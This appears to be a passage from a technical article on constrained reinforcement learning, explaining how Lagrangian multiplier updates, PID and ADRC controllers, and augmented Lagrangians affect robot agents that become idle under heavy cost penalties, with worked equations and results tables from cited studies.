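The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.01, so the same advantage Δ moves the parameter about 25 times more slowly at p = 0.01 than at p = 0.5.

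The delay is longer than that ratio suggests, because a change in θ also has less effect on p when p is small. With a policy learning rate of ε, the probability grows at the rate

ṗ = εΔp²(1 − p)².

The time to return to p = 0.5, in units of 1/(εΔ), is about 13 from p = 0.1, 108 from p = 0.01 and 1,013 from p = 0.001. Each tenfold drop in the probability of acting makes recovery take eight to ten times as long. If training stops before the agent recovers, it looks permanently idle.

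This calculation assumes plain gradient ascent with exact gradients. PPO can recover faster because it takes several gradient steps on each batch of data. With a common setting, its clipping lets an action's probability grow by about 20 per cent per batch, so p could rise from 0.01 to 0.5 in 22 batches if every batch contained enough active steps to show that acting is better. Robots usually sample continuous movements from a bell curve rather than choosing between two actions, so their equivalent of a small p is a narrow curve centred on little or no movement.

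A policy that rarely acts almost never earns a reward that depends on several active steps. If reaching a goal takes five active choices in a row, a policy that chooses to act with probability p = 0.5 succeeds in one attempt out of 32. At p = 0.01, it succeeds in one out of ten billion. Safety Gym also rewards progress towards the goal, so a robot that moves slightly in the right direction still receives some signal, although it no longer gets the larger reward for arriving.

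### Critics and data that describe only idleness

Policy updates usually depend on a critic, and the critic's estimates can still reflect an old penalty. Tessler and colleagues train one critic on the combined signal, reward minus λ times cost. If such a critic was trained when λ was 1.05, it would value careful driving at 15 − 1.05 × 20 = −6 and standing still at 0. When λ has fallen to 0.25, the correct value of careful driving is 10, but the critic will keep ranking it below standing still until it is trained on new examples of driving, which an idle robot doesn't supply.

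*Responsive Safety* uses separate critics for reward and cost because λ can change rapidly, and separate estimates can be recombined at the current λ without retraining. But both critics still learn from what the robot does, and a robot that stands still for thousands of episodes provides no new data about driving.

Stored data can delay the problem or prolong it. Off-policy algorithms keep past experience in a buffer, so examples of useful driving may remain there for a while after the robot stops. If the buffer holds a million steps and discards the oldest first, 1,000 idle episodes of 1,000 steps each replace everything in it.

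PPO, which learns only from recent behaviour, has a reputation for staying with whatever it learns first. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019) describes a contest to control a simulated walker with a prosthetic leg. One team found that once PPO had developed a gait, it couldn't switch to a completely different one. The team began with 50 parallel runs to improve its chances of finding a good gait.

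A policy can plateau without having settled in a trap. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (2026) found stalled PPO agents whose policy updates and gradients were still large. Their steps were too big, so they kept bouncing around a local optimum, and reducing the step size restarted learning immediately. The two causes of a plateau need to be told apart because smaller steps would further delay an agent whose gradient has almost vanished.

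### Robots that stood still

The clearest reports of inaction come from legged robots, whose designers usually penalise effort and rough movement with fixed weights. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in simulation. The robot moved unnaturally when the penalties on joint torque and joint speed were low, and stood still when they were high. The researchers explain that when motion is heavily penalised, standing is already a good local minimum of the training objective.

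The choice of controls probably made standing easier to find. The policy set target positions for ANYmal's joints, which kept the robot standing even before training. With a policy that set torques directly, the robot would have begun by falling over. ANYmal could therefore become idle by continuing to stand, without having to give up walking.

Hwangbo and colleagues avoided the problem by starting the penalties at 30 per cent of their final weight. They advise choosing the starting fraction to prevent the initial tendency to stand still, and say the first hundred training iterations are enough to tune it. The tendency thus appeared early, before the robot had learned a gait that scored as well as standing still. They describe the failure as a problem in developing the method and do not measure how often it happened or how long it would have lasted.

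*Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues, 2023) reports the same problem in a smaller robot. Solo12 was rewarded for matching a commanded velocity and penalized for slipping feet, tilting, jerky joint movements and wasted power, among other things. The researchers observed that the agent may learn to ignore the velocity reward and stand still, because standing still keeps several penalties low at once.

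A robot that stands still can still receive part of the velocity reward, which is proportional to e^(−v²), where v is the difference between the commanded and actual velocity. If it stands still when told to walk forwards at 0.5 metres per second, it receives 78 per cent of the maximum reward. At 1 metre per second it receives 37 per cent, and at 1.5 about 11 per cent. Across the full range of forward, sideways and turning commands used in training, standing still earns an average of 32 per cent. Training also began with low commanded speeds, at which a robot that stands still loses almost none of this reward.

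Aractingi and colleagues compared training with and without a gradual increase in the penalties, using three runs of each. With full penalties from the start, learning was slower and more variable, and final rewards were lower. The robot incurred low penalties but followed the velocity commands poorly through the end of training, which is consistent with standing still or barely moving. The same pattern appeared in runs that introduced rough ground too early, even with gradual penalties, so heavy penalties were not the only cause.

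Raising one penalty after a gradual start had a milder effect. When they increased the weight on power loss from 0 to 4, consumption fell from 17.7 to 10.2 watts and the average velocity error rose from 0.079 to 0.145 metres per second. Even at a weight of 20, which they considered too high for good policies, the error was 0.275. The commanded velocity was 1.5 metres per second, so a stationary robot would have had an error of 1.5.

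In other tasks, agents avoid movement because it is risky. In *Cat-like Jumping and Landing of Legged Robots in Low-gravity*, Rudin, Kolvenbach and colleagues (2021) trained a robot called SpaceBok to turn itself upright in free fall by swinging its legs. If the legs collided, the episode ended with a large penalty. Before careful tuning, several policies did not move at all when the robot started far from upright. Staying still brought a steady penalty for facing the wrong way but avoided the risk of a collision. Under the published reward formula, a robot that starts upside down and never moves loses only about 16 points over a full 1,000-step episode.

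In a harder version of the task, with rotation in three dimensions, the reward oscillated and at times fell below what a motionless robot would have earned, because the policy could turn the robot but kept turning it the wrong way. About halfway through training, after roughly 100 million steps, the reward suddenly rose and the robot learned to right itself. This agent was active throughout, so it isn't an example of recovery from idleness. But it shows that a long unproductive phase can end without intervention, which is a reason not to declare failure too soon.

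Very strict enforcement can stop learning for a different reason. *CaT* (2024) trained a legged robot to cross obstacles and compared its method with one that ended an episode as soon as the robot broke a constraint. The robot trained with the stricter method learned nothing. *CaT* suggests that an untrained robot always violates some constraint, so its episodes ended before it could receive any useful feedback.

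Tessler and colleagues set a limit of 25 per cent of the maximum on the average torque of six simulated robots. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, scored 2,989.5 with no penalty. With a fixed penalty multiplier (λ), it scored −0.4 at λ = 0.1 and −2.4 at λ = 100. Average torque was about 14 per cent in both cases, so the motors were working even though the robot earned nothing. With the adaptive multiplier, it scored 1,547.1 at a torque of 26.7 per cent, slightly over the limit. Swimmer came closer to inactivity at λ = 100, where it used 2.4 per cent torque and scored 11.7, against 72.7 with the adaptive multiplier.

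These results show that a heavy penalty early in training can make inaction attractive, and they suggest that an agent may then fail to find anything better. In almost all of them, the penalty was fixed or followed a schedule, so no multiplier rose in response to violations or came back down afterward. In the one direct comparison of fixed and adaptive penalties, Tessler and colleagues found that the adaptive multiplier usually avoided the low rewards that the heavy fixed penalties produced.

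### Fine-tuning with a badly matched multiplier

In *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024) trained robot policies on recorded data, then continued training them in a live simulation with SAC-Lag, which uses an adaptive multiplier. They noticed a kind of inertia in which, for a long period after live training began, the cost stayed far below the limit while the reward was low and did not improve.

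They give two explanations. The first is that the critics from the first stage are wrong for the second. Training on recorded data deliberately exaggerates the cost of unfamiliar actions, and most recorded actions have no cost, so the policy tends to stay close to the recorded actions. The second is that the first stage's final multiplier, λ, doesn't suit live training. On BallCircle, where a ball earns reward by moving in a circle within a cost limit of 20, one first-stage algorithm ended with λ at about 1,500, whereas live training needed about 0.65.

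The size of this mismatch would matter if training carried the old multiplier over. With a limit of 20 and a learning rate of 0.01, the basic update can lower λ by at most 0.2, so going from 1,500 to 0.65 would take about 7,500 updates, and the BallCircle runs lasted 500. Chen and colleagues say that a poor starting value can cause stagnation, but their experiment on starting values compared 0.65 with zero and did not test a value that was too high. Starting at zero led to large violations and slower learning.

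The BallCircle scores show the inertia. Marvel, the method Chen and colleagues propose, retrains the critics before live training and adjusts λ with an adaptive form of PID control. They also adapted SO2, an earlier method for continuing from recorded data, to handle costs. Each entry gives reward and then cost, averaged over five seeds.

| Method | Before live training | After 100 updates | After 500 updates |
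|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | 166.0 / 11.0 | 54.7 / 0.0 | 176.6 / 18.5 |
| SO2 | 166.0 / 11.0 | 54.4 / 0.0 | 58.4 / 2.0 |
| Marvel | 166.0 / 11.0 | 580.3 / 19.2 | 603.9 / 19.8 |

Under direct fine-tuning, the reward fell by two thirds while the cost dropped to zero, and then the reward recovered. SO2's reward fell just as far and stayed low, although Marvel showed that a policy within the limit could earn ten times as much. Judged by scores alone, the SO2 run resembles inaction collapse. However, 500 updates is a short time for judging whether the collapse is lasting, and a reward of 58 suggests that the ball was still moving.

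SO2's critics are a more likely cause of its low reward than a high multiplier. Before retraining, the reward critic's ranking of recorded actions on BallCircle had a correlation of −0.39 with the returns the policy achieved, so it tended to rank worse actions higher. After retraining, the correlation was 0.83. The multiplier λ, by contrast, should soon have reached zero. All the methods in the table used the same adaptive controller, and when the cost is at 0 against a limit of 20, its integral term falls at every update and its proportional term is negative.

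Chen and colleagues also retrained the critics one at a time. Retraining only the cost critic left the agent with a reward of 64.1 and a cost of 5.3, close to SO2's result. Retraining only the reward critic produced a reward of 364.7 and a cost of 11.2. Using the adaptive controller without retraining either critic worked about as badly as direct fine-tuning. An outdated reward critic can therefore keep an agent passive even when the multiplier is free to decrease.

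The study's other first-stage algorithm, which had ended with λ near 1,500, didn't consistently produce inactivity either. On BallCircle, direct fine-tuning of its policy ended with a cost of 100, five times the limit. In CarRun, where a car has to drive fast within the same limit, SO2 started from this algorithm's policy and ended with a cost of zero and a reward of −59.6, while Marvel got a reward of 510.5 at a cost of 19.2. We can't tell from the scores whether the car was parked or driving uselessly.

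### Runs that record both the multiplier and the behaviour

Few published runs include both λ and the agent's activity, and none of these studies reports a run in which the agent stayed idle after λ spiked and came back down. This evidence may be missing partly because papers on constrained learning usually plot reward and cost but not how much the agent moves.

*ECO* (2026) does record the multiplier alongside a measure of activity, and its robot did not become inactive. A simulated humanoid had to walk within an energy limit of 60 joules. The multiplier, λ, started at zero and was updated at learning rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The smallest rate allowed higher energy use at first, because violations accumulated before λ grew large enough to limit them. After some early fluctuation, energy use settled at about 60 joules at all three rates, much more than a robot that had stopped walking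 would have used.

*Responsive Safety* contrasts the run whose multiplier swung between extremes with a steadier one in which the agent could learn from reward at every iteration. This implies that in the first run, reward learning repeatedly stopped when the cost took nearly all the weight. These interruptions would lower returns even if the robot never stood still, and the paper does not report that it became idle.

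The drone experiments by Tan and colleagues come closest to showing that a policy can be stuck. Simulated quadrotors had to fly around four cylinders to a target, and the study tested each policy on 10,240 routes. With λ fixed at 4, every drone arrived, but 99 per cent flew through an obstacle. At λ = 16, 68 per cent arrived, and at λ = 32 only 19 per cent did. The study measured arrivals but not movement, so the drones that didn't arrive may have hovered, flown too slowly or stopped behind an obstacle.

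Even with the penalty at λ = 32, flying to the target was a far better choice than what the drones learned to do. In this study, a policy's score is its task cost plus λ times its safety cost, and lower scores are better. The policy trained at λ = 32 had an average task cost of 12.05 and an average safety cost of 0.504, for a score of about 28. Another policy in the same comparison, trained with a different penalty formula, reached the target every time, with an average task cost of 1.70 and an average safety cost of 0.019. At λ = 32 it would score about 2.3. The test conditions differed somewhat from those in training, but hardly enough to explain a gap of that size.

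The adaptive run in the same study started with λ at 8 and settled at 2.29. All its drones arrived and 0.44 per cent hit an obstacle, so the run recovered from a high starting penalty. The drones were also much safer than those trained with λ fixed at 4, even though the final λ was lower. If behaviour depended only on the current λ, the lower value should have made them take more risks.

One explanation is that the drones learned to fly around obstacles under the higher penalty early in training and kept doing so as λ fell. If so, the early penalty had a lasting effect on the policy, as the last step of inaction collapse requires, but here the effect was useful caution. Tan and colleagues credit the adaptation of λ in general and did not test whether its starting value was responsible.

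They also trained with a safety cost that had no upper bound. A deep collision then raised λ sharply, while a safe flight barely lowered it, and λ kept climbing throughout training. That run would have been a good place to check whether drones stopped flying, but the study reports only how λ changed.

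## How does PID control change the multiplier, and what did the experiments find?

The basic update sets λ from the running total of violations alone. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel added the size of the current violation and the latest rise in cost. This makes the rule a form of PID (proportional, integral, derivative) control, which engineers widely use to hold a machine at a chosen setting. Here the setting is the cost limit, and training adjusts λ to bring the cost to that limit.

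### The algorithm, line by line

The designer chooses three gains, K_P, K_I and K_D, none of them negative. The accumulated violation I and the previous cost J_prev both start at zero. At each training iteration the algorithm measures the cost J_C and computes

Δ = J_C − d

∂ = max(0, J_C − J_prev)

I ← max(0, I + Δ)

λ = max(0, K_PΔ + K_I I + K_D∂)

and then stores J_C as the new J_prev.

Δ is the current violation, which is negative when the agent is under its limit. ∂ is the rise in cost since the last measurement. Falls count as zero, so this term resists increases in cost without slowing decreases. The third line updates the running total, I, and stops it from going below zero. Without that floor, a long compliant period would make I negative, and later violations would have to cancel that out before I could raise λ. The last line adds the three signals and prevents the penalty from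 becoming a reward for cost.

Setting K_P and K_D to zero recovers the basic update, with K_I as its learning rate η. The integral term, I, can't be dropped, because when the cost stays at the limit, Δ and ∂ are both zero and nothing else can hold λ at its balancing value.

The table applies the rule to five invented costs, with d = 25, K_P = K_D = 0.01 and K_I = 0.001. Before the first of these, the cost was 25 and the integral I was zero.

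| Cost | Δ | I | ∂ | λ, PID | λ, basic update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 0.735 | 0.035 |
| 60 | 35 | 70 | 0 | 0.420 | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 | 75 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.075 |
| 10 | −15 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0.060 |
| 20 | −5 | 55 | 10 | 0.105 | 0.055 |

In the third row, the cost is still above the limit, so the basic update is still raising λ. The PID rule, however, has cut λ by 70 per cent because the violation has shrunk. In the fifth row, the agent is within its limit, but the PID rule raises λ because the cost is going up.

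The total I has a lower bound but no upper bound. During a long violation it grows as it does in the basic update, and the other two terms do not reduce it. PID control can therefore reduce the effects of windup, but it does not rule windup out. For this reason, *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* replaces the total with a weighted average.

### Where the extra damping comes from

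In Platt and Barr's equations, the policy's parameters x obey ẍ = −Aẋ − λ̇∇g, where g is the violation and A supplies the friction. Under the basic update, λ̇ = αg. Adding a proportional term of strength β makes λ the sum of α times the accumulated violation and β times the current one, so that

λ̇ = αg + βġ.

The violation changes only because the policy does, which means ġ = ∇gᵀẋ. Substituting both expressions gives

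ẍ + (A + β∇g∇gᵀ)ẋ + αg∇g = 0.

The spring term, αg∇g, is unchanged, but the friction now includes β∇g∇gᵀ. If the policy moves with velocity v, the strength of this extra drag is β(∇gᵀv)², which is positive when the cost changes and zero when it doesn't. Proportional control therefore damps swings in cost without resisting learning that doesn't affect the cost.

The effect is clearest where the original system had no friction at all, with reward rx and cost cx. The violation then obeys

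g̈ + βc²ġ + αc²g = 0,

and it stops oscillating once β reaches 2√α/c.

A derivative term, by contrast, slows the swings but doesn't make them die out. With λ̇ = αg + γg̈, the same example becomes (1 + γc²)g̈ + αc²g = 0, which describes a heavier weight on the same spring. Stooke and colleagues note that derivative control acts predictively but may be prone to instability. The equation is simpler than their algorithm, whose derivative term ignores falls in cost.

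An older method gets similar damping by adding the squared violation to the training objective. This also adds a second curvature term that may work against the damping, and Stooke and colleagues count the absence of that term as an advantage of their rule. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) shows that the two approaches are interchangeable for equality constraints, but only conjectures a similar relationship for inequalities, such as a cost limit.

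### The worked example under a PI rule

In the earlier example of an agent that chooses its activity a, the friction near the optimum was 40ε, where ε is the policy's learning rate. The cost curve has a slope of 100 there, so a proportional gain β adds 10,000εβ to the friction. A gain of 0.01 raises the friction to 140ε. The policy and multiplier then stop oscillating when ε exceeds about 2α, compared with 25α under the basic update.

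When α = 0.001 and ε = 0.004, activity under the basic update swings around 0.5, and each swing is about a quarter as large as the one before. With the proportional term, activity settles without oscillating.

That calculation assumes the policy responds slowly but continuously. The delay in the original example was harsher, because the agent stayed fully active for 20 updates and then went idle. The table compares several rules in that case, all with K_I = 0.001.

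| Rule | λ after 20 updates at full activity | λ after one idle update | Idle updates until λ is 0.2 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic update | 1.5 | 1.475 | 52 |
| PI, K_P = 0.01 | 2.25 | 1.225 | 42 |
| PI, K_P = 0.01, smoothed | 2.25 | 2.175 | 46 |
| PI, K_P = 0.052 | 5.4 | 0.175 | 1 |

The proportional term raises the peak because it adds to the penalty for as long as the violation lasts. Once the agent is idle, the term subtracts K_P × 25 from λ, while the integral part falls by K_I × 25 per update. The proportional term therefore shortens the decline by K_P/K_I updates, which is ten in the second row.

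The third row includes smoothing of the proportional signal. Because cost measurements are noisy, Stooke and colleagues kept 95 per cent of the signal's old value at each iteration. If the smoothed violation has reached 75 when the agent goes idle, it stays positive and keeps adding to λ for another 27 updates. Smoothing therefore brings back some of the delay that proportional control was meant to remove.

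A low λ during an idle spell, as in the last row, doesn't guarantee a low λ when the agent starts moving again, because the accumulated total has barely changed. If the agent now resumes work at a cost of exactly 25, the proportional term becomes zero and λ jumps back to about 1.475. Under every rule in the table, the integral part takes 52 idle updates to fall to 0.2.

### What the Safety Gym experiments measured

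Stooke and colleagues added their rule to PPO and tested it on four Safety Gym tasks. The Point robot had to reach goals with a cost limit of 25, and the wheeled Car robot had to press buttons with a limit of 50. The Doggo robot did a harder version of the goal task with a limit of 50, and a button task with limits between 50 and 200. Unconstrained PPO far exceeded all of these limits. The researchers set the gains by hand, trying K_P at 0, 0.25 and 1 across a wide range of K_I.

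On Doggo's button task with K_I = 0.01, both cost and return oscillated under the basic update. A proportional gain of 1 damped the oscillations at all four limits. On the goal task, proportional control reduced most cost swings to the noise level when K_I was above 0.0001. Returns stayed fairly high as long as K_I was below 0.1.

The researchers compared settings by summing the amount by which the cost exceeded its limit at each training iteration. Proportional control lowered this total on all four tasks when K_I was below 0.1. At higher values, the fast integral term dominated. On Doggo's goal task, proportional control also reached combinations of high return and low violation that integral control alone could not reach at any K_I. These results were the best on the benchmark at the time.

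The violation total alone can't show whether a robot was idle, because a robot that stands still adds nothing to it. Stooke and colleagues mainly wanted to stop agents from breaking limits during training, and they didn't measure how much the robots moved.

The run closest to the problem of excessive caution is the one described earlier, on Doggo's button task, in which fast integral control (K_I = 0.1) made the penalty weight swing between extremes. The researchers tracked that weight as

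u = λ/(1 + λ),

which is cost's share of each policy update. In another run, with K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, u stayed fairly steady, the cost swings mostly disappeared and returns were high.

Derivative control removed the initial cost overshoot under both the integral and PI rules. In two further tests, the researchers loosened the cost limit after 5 million steps, from 10 to 35 for Point and from 50 to 100 for Car. The derivative term made the cost rise more gradually towards the new limit.

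They consider this gradual rise useful for safety monitoring, but it could be a drawback for an idle agent, which has to raise its cost to start working. In the worked example with K_D = 0.01, a rise in cost from 0 to 25 between two measurements would add 0.25 to λ. This is more than the balancing value, even though the agent never breaks the limit. The published implementation measures the rise over 15 iterations and smooths it, so the extra penalty would last longer than one update.

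### Choosing the gains

PID control gives the designer more numbers to set, as notes *CSPO* (2026), which describes it as a baseline. *LOCU* (2026) tested it on a task with several constraints, each with its own multiplier, using gains similar to those in the original experiments. Only a narrow range of gains, including K_I = 0.001, tracked the limits with relative stability. Because the multipliers all act on the same policy, a correction for one cost can disturb another, and *LOCU* suggests that this makes PID control less robust than it is with a single constraint.

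A tight limit can also cause the penalty to spike. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) uses a PID rule to set the penalty on a dialogue agent for using vouchers. With a target rate of 30 per cent, training stabilised fairly smoothly. With a target of 20 per cent, the penalty spiked a second time between steps 60 and 80, as the agent drifted back over its limit.

The right gains also depend on the scale of the rewards, as the basic update's learning rate does. Stooke and colleagues remove this dependence by rescaling the cost gradient, so that the policy moves in the direction

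(1 − u)∇J_R − us∇J_C, where s = |∇J_R| / |∇J_C|.

The factor s gives the two gradients equal length, so reward and cost always have equal weight when λ = 1. This makes 1 a natural starting value for λ, although the experiments started from zero.

The experiments tested rescaling on Point's goal task with rewards at 0.1, 1 and 10 times their normal size. Without rescaling, the runs differed greatly, and at the largest reward scale λ had not settled by the end of training. With rescaling, the learning curves were nearly identical. Another version of rescaling, based on how far each gradient would change the agent's behaviour, also worked but gave less uniform results.

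An idle agent could be a difficult case for this method. If the agent's cost is already zero, the estimated cost gradient may be mostly noise, and dividing by the gradient's length would amplify that noise to the size of the reward gradient. The experiments didn't cover this case.

### νPI and the trouble with momentum

Sohrabi and colleagues developed a related controller called νPI, after the Greek letter nu. It has no derivative term. At each step it smooths the violation e and then updates the multiplier:

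ξ_t = νξ_{t−1} + (1 − ν)e_t

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + K_I e_t + K_P(ξ_t − ξ_{t−1})

For an inequality constraint, λ again stays at or above zero. The weight ν, between 0 and 1, sets how much smoothing the proportional term gets, and ν = 0 gives an ordinary PI rule.

The second line shows how the controller can lower λ before the agent complies. Suppose ν = 0 and K_P is ten times K_I. If the violation shrinks by more than about 9 per cent in one step, λ falls even though the agent is still over its limit. If it shrinks by less, λ rises more slowly than under the basic update, and if it grows, λ rises faster.

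Sohrabi and colleagues also proved that ordinary momentum is a special case of νPI. For a step size η and a momentum coefficient m, the equivalent settings are ν = m and

K_I = η/(1 − m), K_P = −ηm/(1 − m)².

Positive momentum thus amounts to a negative proportional gain. The earlier momentum example, with η = 0.0001 and m = 0.9, is a νPI controller with K_I = 0.001 and K_P = −0.009. A positive K_P adds friction, so a negative one removes it. In the frictionless example, momentum makes the swings grow instead of staying the same size.

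Negative momentum gives a small positive K_P. Dividing the two formulas gives K_P/K_I = −m/(1 − m), which stays below one half for any m above −1. This may explain why negative momentum helped little in the experiments.

In the earlier classification problem, only νPI settled at the right multipliers. The task was to train a support-vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups by the widest possible margin, on measurements of iris flowers, with one constraint per flower. νPI needed a proportional gain (K_P) of at least 1 to succeed, and larger values widened the range of K_I that worked. Every method that didn't diverge classified all the flowers correctly, so the wrong multipliers could not have been detected from accuracy alone.

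The image-recognition test is more relevant to overshoot into excessive caution, because it measured how far the network stayed below its limit on active connections. The basic update left some layers almost 28 percentage points below the limit. With νPI and K_P = 8, the layers ended between 1.7 points below the limit and 0.1 above it, and test accuracy rose from 84.1 to 86.2 per cent. Negative momentum of −0.5 left layers 8 to 27 points below the limit, and accuracy was 83.6 per cent.

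In a version with a single limit for the whole network, raising K_P steadily reduced the overshoot until the network ended up slightly over its limit. Because raising K_P always shifts the result in the same direction, a designer can find a good value by repeatedly halving the search range. A neural network with too few connections and an idle agent have the same underlying cause, a multiplier that stays too high after the constraint is met, and proportional control largely removed it in this experiment.

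The fairness experiment showed that smoothing can be worth the delay it adds. A classifier trained on census data had to give positive predictions at the same rate to ten groups defined by race and gender. Without smoothing, the proportional term amplified noise in the measured violations and made the multipliers unstable. With smoothing at ν = 0.99, the multipliers settled faster than under the basic update, and training accuracy was 92.4 per cent rather than 89 per cent. The largest violation at the end of training was about 1.7 per cent with both methods, compared with 20 per cent for an unconstrained classifier.

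### A comparison that found little difference

In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) compared PID control with the basic update while testing their own method. They used TRPO, a predecessor of PPO that limits the size of each policy update, and set K_P to 0.1 and K_I to 0.01. PID control made training somewhat steadier, but they saw no significant difference in performance even after considerable tuning.

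The table gives their training results. A higher task score is better, and the last column gives the cost that 90 per cent of episodes did not exceed.

| Task | Rule | Task score | Mean cost | 90th-percentile cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | Basic | −61.15 | 6.4 | 12.4 |
| Reacher | PID | −61.17 | 5.7 | 10.0 |
| Point Goal | Basic | 2.96 | 19.2 | 52 |
| Point Goal | PID | 2.90 | 18.2 | 52 |
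| Car Goal | Basic | 2.91 | 16.7 | 51 |
| Car Goal | PID | 2.91 | 13.7 | 48 |

The two Goal tasks are a weak test of any multiplier rule because Sootla and colleagues had set the cost limit at roughly the unconstrained algorithm's average cost. On Point Goal, the limit was 20, and unconstrained TRPO already averaged 16.2. A rule that prevents overshoot can't show much benefit when few violations build up.

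In Reacher, a robot arm has to avoid a forbidden region. The cost limit was 10, and the average cost without the constraint was 18.2. PID control reduced the highest-cost episodes without a noticeable loss in task score, although none of the Lagrangian methods converged. The comparison shows that PID control isn't always worth the extra tuning, but it doesn't contradict the earlier results on tasks where the constraint was hard to meet.

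### A controller with a moving target

In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that PID rules still react late and depend too much on hand-tuned gains. They use active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which estimates the combined effect of everything other than λ that affects the cost, including reward learning and measurement noise, and adjusts λ to cancel it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists this method among recent attempts to make the multiplier more responsive.

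The controller first replaces the fixed limit with a target that starts at the agent's current cost and glides down to d. If the cost starts at J₀ with no upward or downward trend, the target at time t is

r(t) = d + (J₀ − d)(1 + ct)e^(−ct),

where c sets the speed. In the worked example, with J₀ = 100, d = 25 and c = 0.1, the target after 20 updates is about 55. An agent that has stayed at full activity has then accumulated an error of about 400, against 1,500 under the fixed limit, so there is far less windup. If the agent now goes idle, it is 55 below the target instead of 25, which also makes the accumulated error fall more than twice as fast at first.

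The estimate of outside disturbances depends on a second number, ω, which training adjusts according to how abruptly the cost has been changing. After some algebra, the whole rule becomes a PID rule around the moving target, plus a small correction for the target's acceleration. Its gains are

K_P = k₁ + ωk₂, K_I = ωk₁ and K_D = k₂ + ω,

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that the designer sets. The real additions to PID control are thus the moving target and gains that adjust themselves. Zhang and colleagues prove that the cost stays close to its target in a simplified model where λ acts directly on the cost's acceleration. They don't claim that every episode is safe or that the policy reaches the best solution.

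In experiments, ADRC cut the share of episodes that broke the limit by up to 74 per cent, the average size of violations by up to 89 per cent and the average cost by up to 67 per cent. The next table shows results for PPO on four tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five random seeds. Each entry gives the percentage of training episodes over the limit, followed by the average cost.

| Task | Basic update | PID | ADRC |
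|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 90 / 84 | 85 / 69 | 50 / 34 |
| CarCircle | 47 / 34 | 53 / 31 | 21 / 19 |
| RacecarGoal | 81 / 54 | 72 / 49 | 47 / 30 |
| RacecarPush | 58 / 36 | 71 / 50 | 47 / 29 |

PID control did worse than the basic update on RacecarPush and had mixed results on CarCircle. The PID rule also had a lower integral gain, 0.01 against 0.035, and used the same gains on every task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra terms. It does show that PID control with default settings can fail to help. Results varied widely between seeds, and ADRC's advantage was smaller with some other algorithms. With DDPG, an off-policy method, more than 98 per cent of CarButton episodes broke the limit under all three rules.

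Zhang and colleagues removed the moving target and the self-adjusting gain one at a time to see which part of the controller mattered. On RacecarGoal with PPO, the agent broke the limit in 33 per cent of episodes under the full controller. With either part removed, the share was between 54 and 65 per cent, still below the 79 per cent under the PID rule in that comparison.

The share of episodes over the limit is a poor guide to overcaution. The constraint applies to the average cost, so a policy that uses its allowance exactly may exceed the limit in about half of its episodes, while an idle policy never does. Rewards are more informative. On two tasks that limit a simulated robot's speed, Zhang and colleagues report average reward and average cost during training:

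| Task and algorithm | PID, reward / cost | ADRC, reward / cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 1,366 / 23.9 | 1,156 / 17.4 |
| Hopper, TRPO | 1,448 / 24.4 | 1,081 / 12.0 |
| Swimmer, PPO | 32.5 / 23.6 | 29.1 / 18.3 |
| Swimmer, TRPO | 27.7 / 22.5 | 35.7 / 20.8 |

All of these averages are within the limit of 25. PID control used most of the allowance and earned more reward than ADRC in three of the four comparisons. On Hopper with TRPO, ADRC used less than half of the allowance and earned 25 per cent less reward than PID control. The robot was clearly still moving, but part of the improvement in safety came from caution that the constraint didn't require.

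The same trade-off appeared when Zhang and colleagues added their ADRC controller to RCPO, Tessler and colleagues' algorithm, for the running robot HalfCheetah. Violations during training fell from 18 per cent of episodes to none. In the final evaluation, standard RCPO earned a reward of 2,297 at a cost of 15.0, and the version with ADRC earned 1,642 at a cost of 10.2. Both complied with the constraint, so ADRC lowered the reward without improving final compliance, although three seeds are too few to measure the difference precisely.

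Noise may push the controller further in this direction. When the researchers added a moderate amount of noise to Swimmer's training with TRPO, average cost fell from 20.8 to 8.0 and reward from 35.7 to 16.2. Violations became rarer, which the paper presents as robustness, but the agent was incurring only a third of the cost it was allowed. A smaller amount of noise cut reward to 22.4 while cost barely changed, at 21.9, so caution can't explain all of the lost reward.

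## How do damped and augmented Lagrangians reduce overshoot?

While PID control changes the rule that sets λ, the older method mentioned above keeps that rule and adds a penalty on the squared violation to the score the policy learns from. Platt and Barr called their version the modified differential method of multipliers, and optimisation textbooks call the penalised score an augmented Lagrangian.

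### A penalty on the squared violation

As before, let g be the violation, J_C − d, and let f be the negative of the reward. For a constraint that must hold exactly, the modified method minimises

f + λg + (c/2)g²,

where c is the penalty strength, a constant that the designer chooses. The policy parameters x move downhill on this score while λ adds up violations as usual:

ẋ = −∇f − (λ + cg)∇g

λ̇ = αg

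The policy therefore responds to λ + cg instead of λ alone. When a violation appears, the cg term raises the penalty at once, before λ has grown.

The squared penalty can't replace the multiplier. Platt and Barr warn that a penalty alone may fail to satisfy the constraint when other forces act on the system. In the earlier example, an agent with activity a earns 20a at a cost of 100a², and the cost limit is 25. With c = 0.01 and no multiplier, the agent settles at an activity of 0.64 and a cost of 41. Bringing the cost down to 26 takes a penalty about 20 times as strong, and no finite penalty brings it to exactly 25, because the penalty disappears there while the reward still favors more activity. A multiplier supplies the steady pressure needed to offset the reward at the limit.

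### The effective multiplier under a cost limit

Squaring the violation would also punish an agent for staying under its limit. To avoid this, the method adds a slack variable p, which can't be negative, and requires g + p = 0. The terms that depend on p are

λ(g + p) + (c/2)(g + p)².

Their slope with respect to p is zero when g + p = −λ/c, so the best choice is p = max(0, −g − λ/c). Putting this back into the score gives

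−J_R + (1/2c)[max(0, λ + cg)² − λ²],

and the gradient of that expression is

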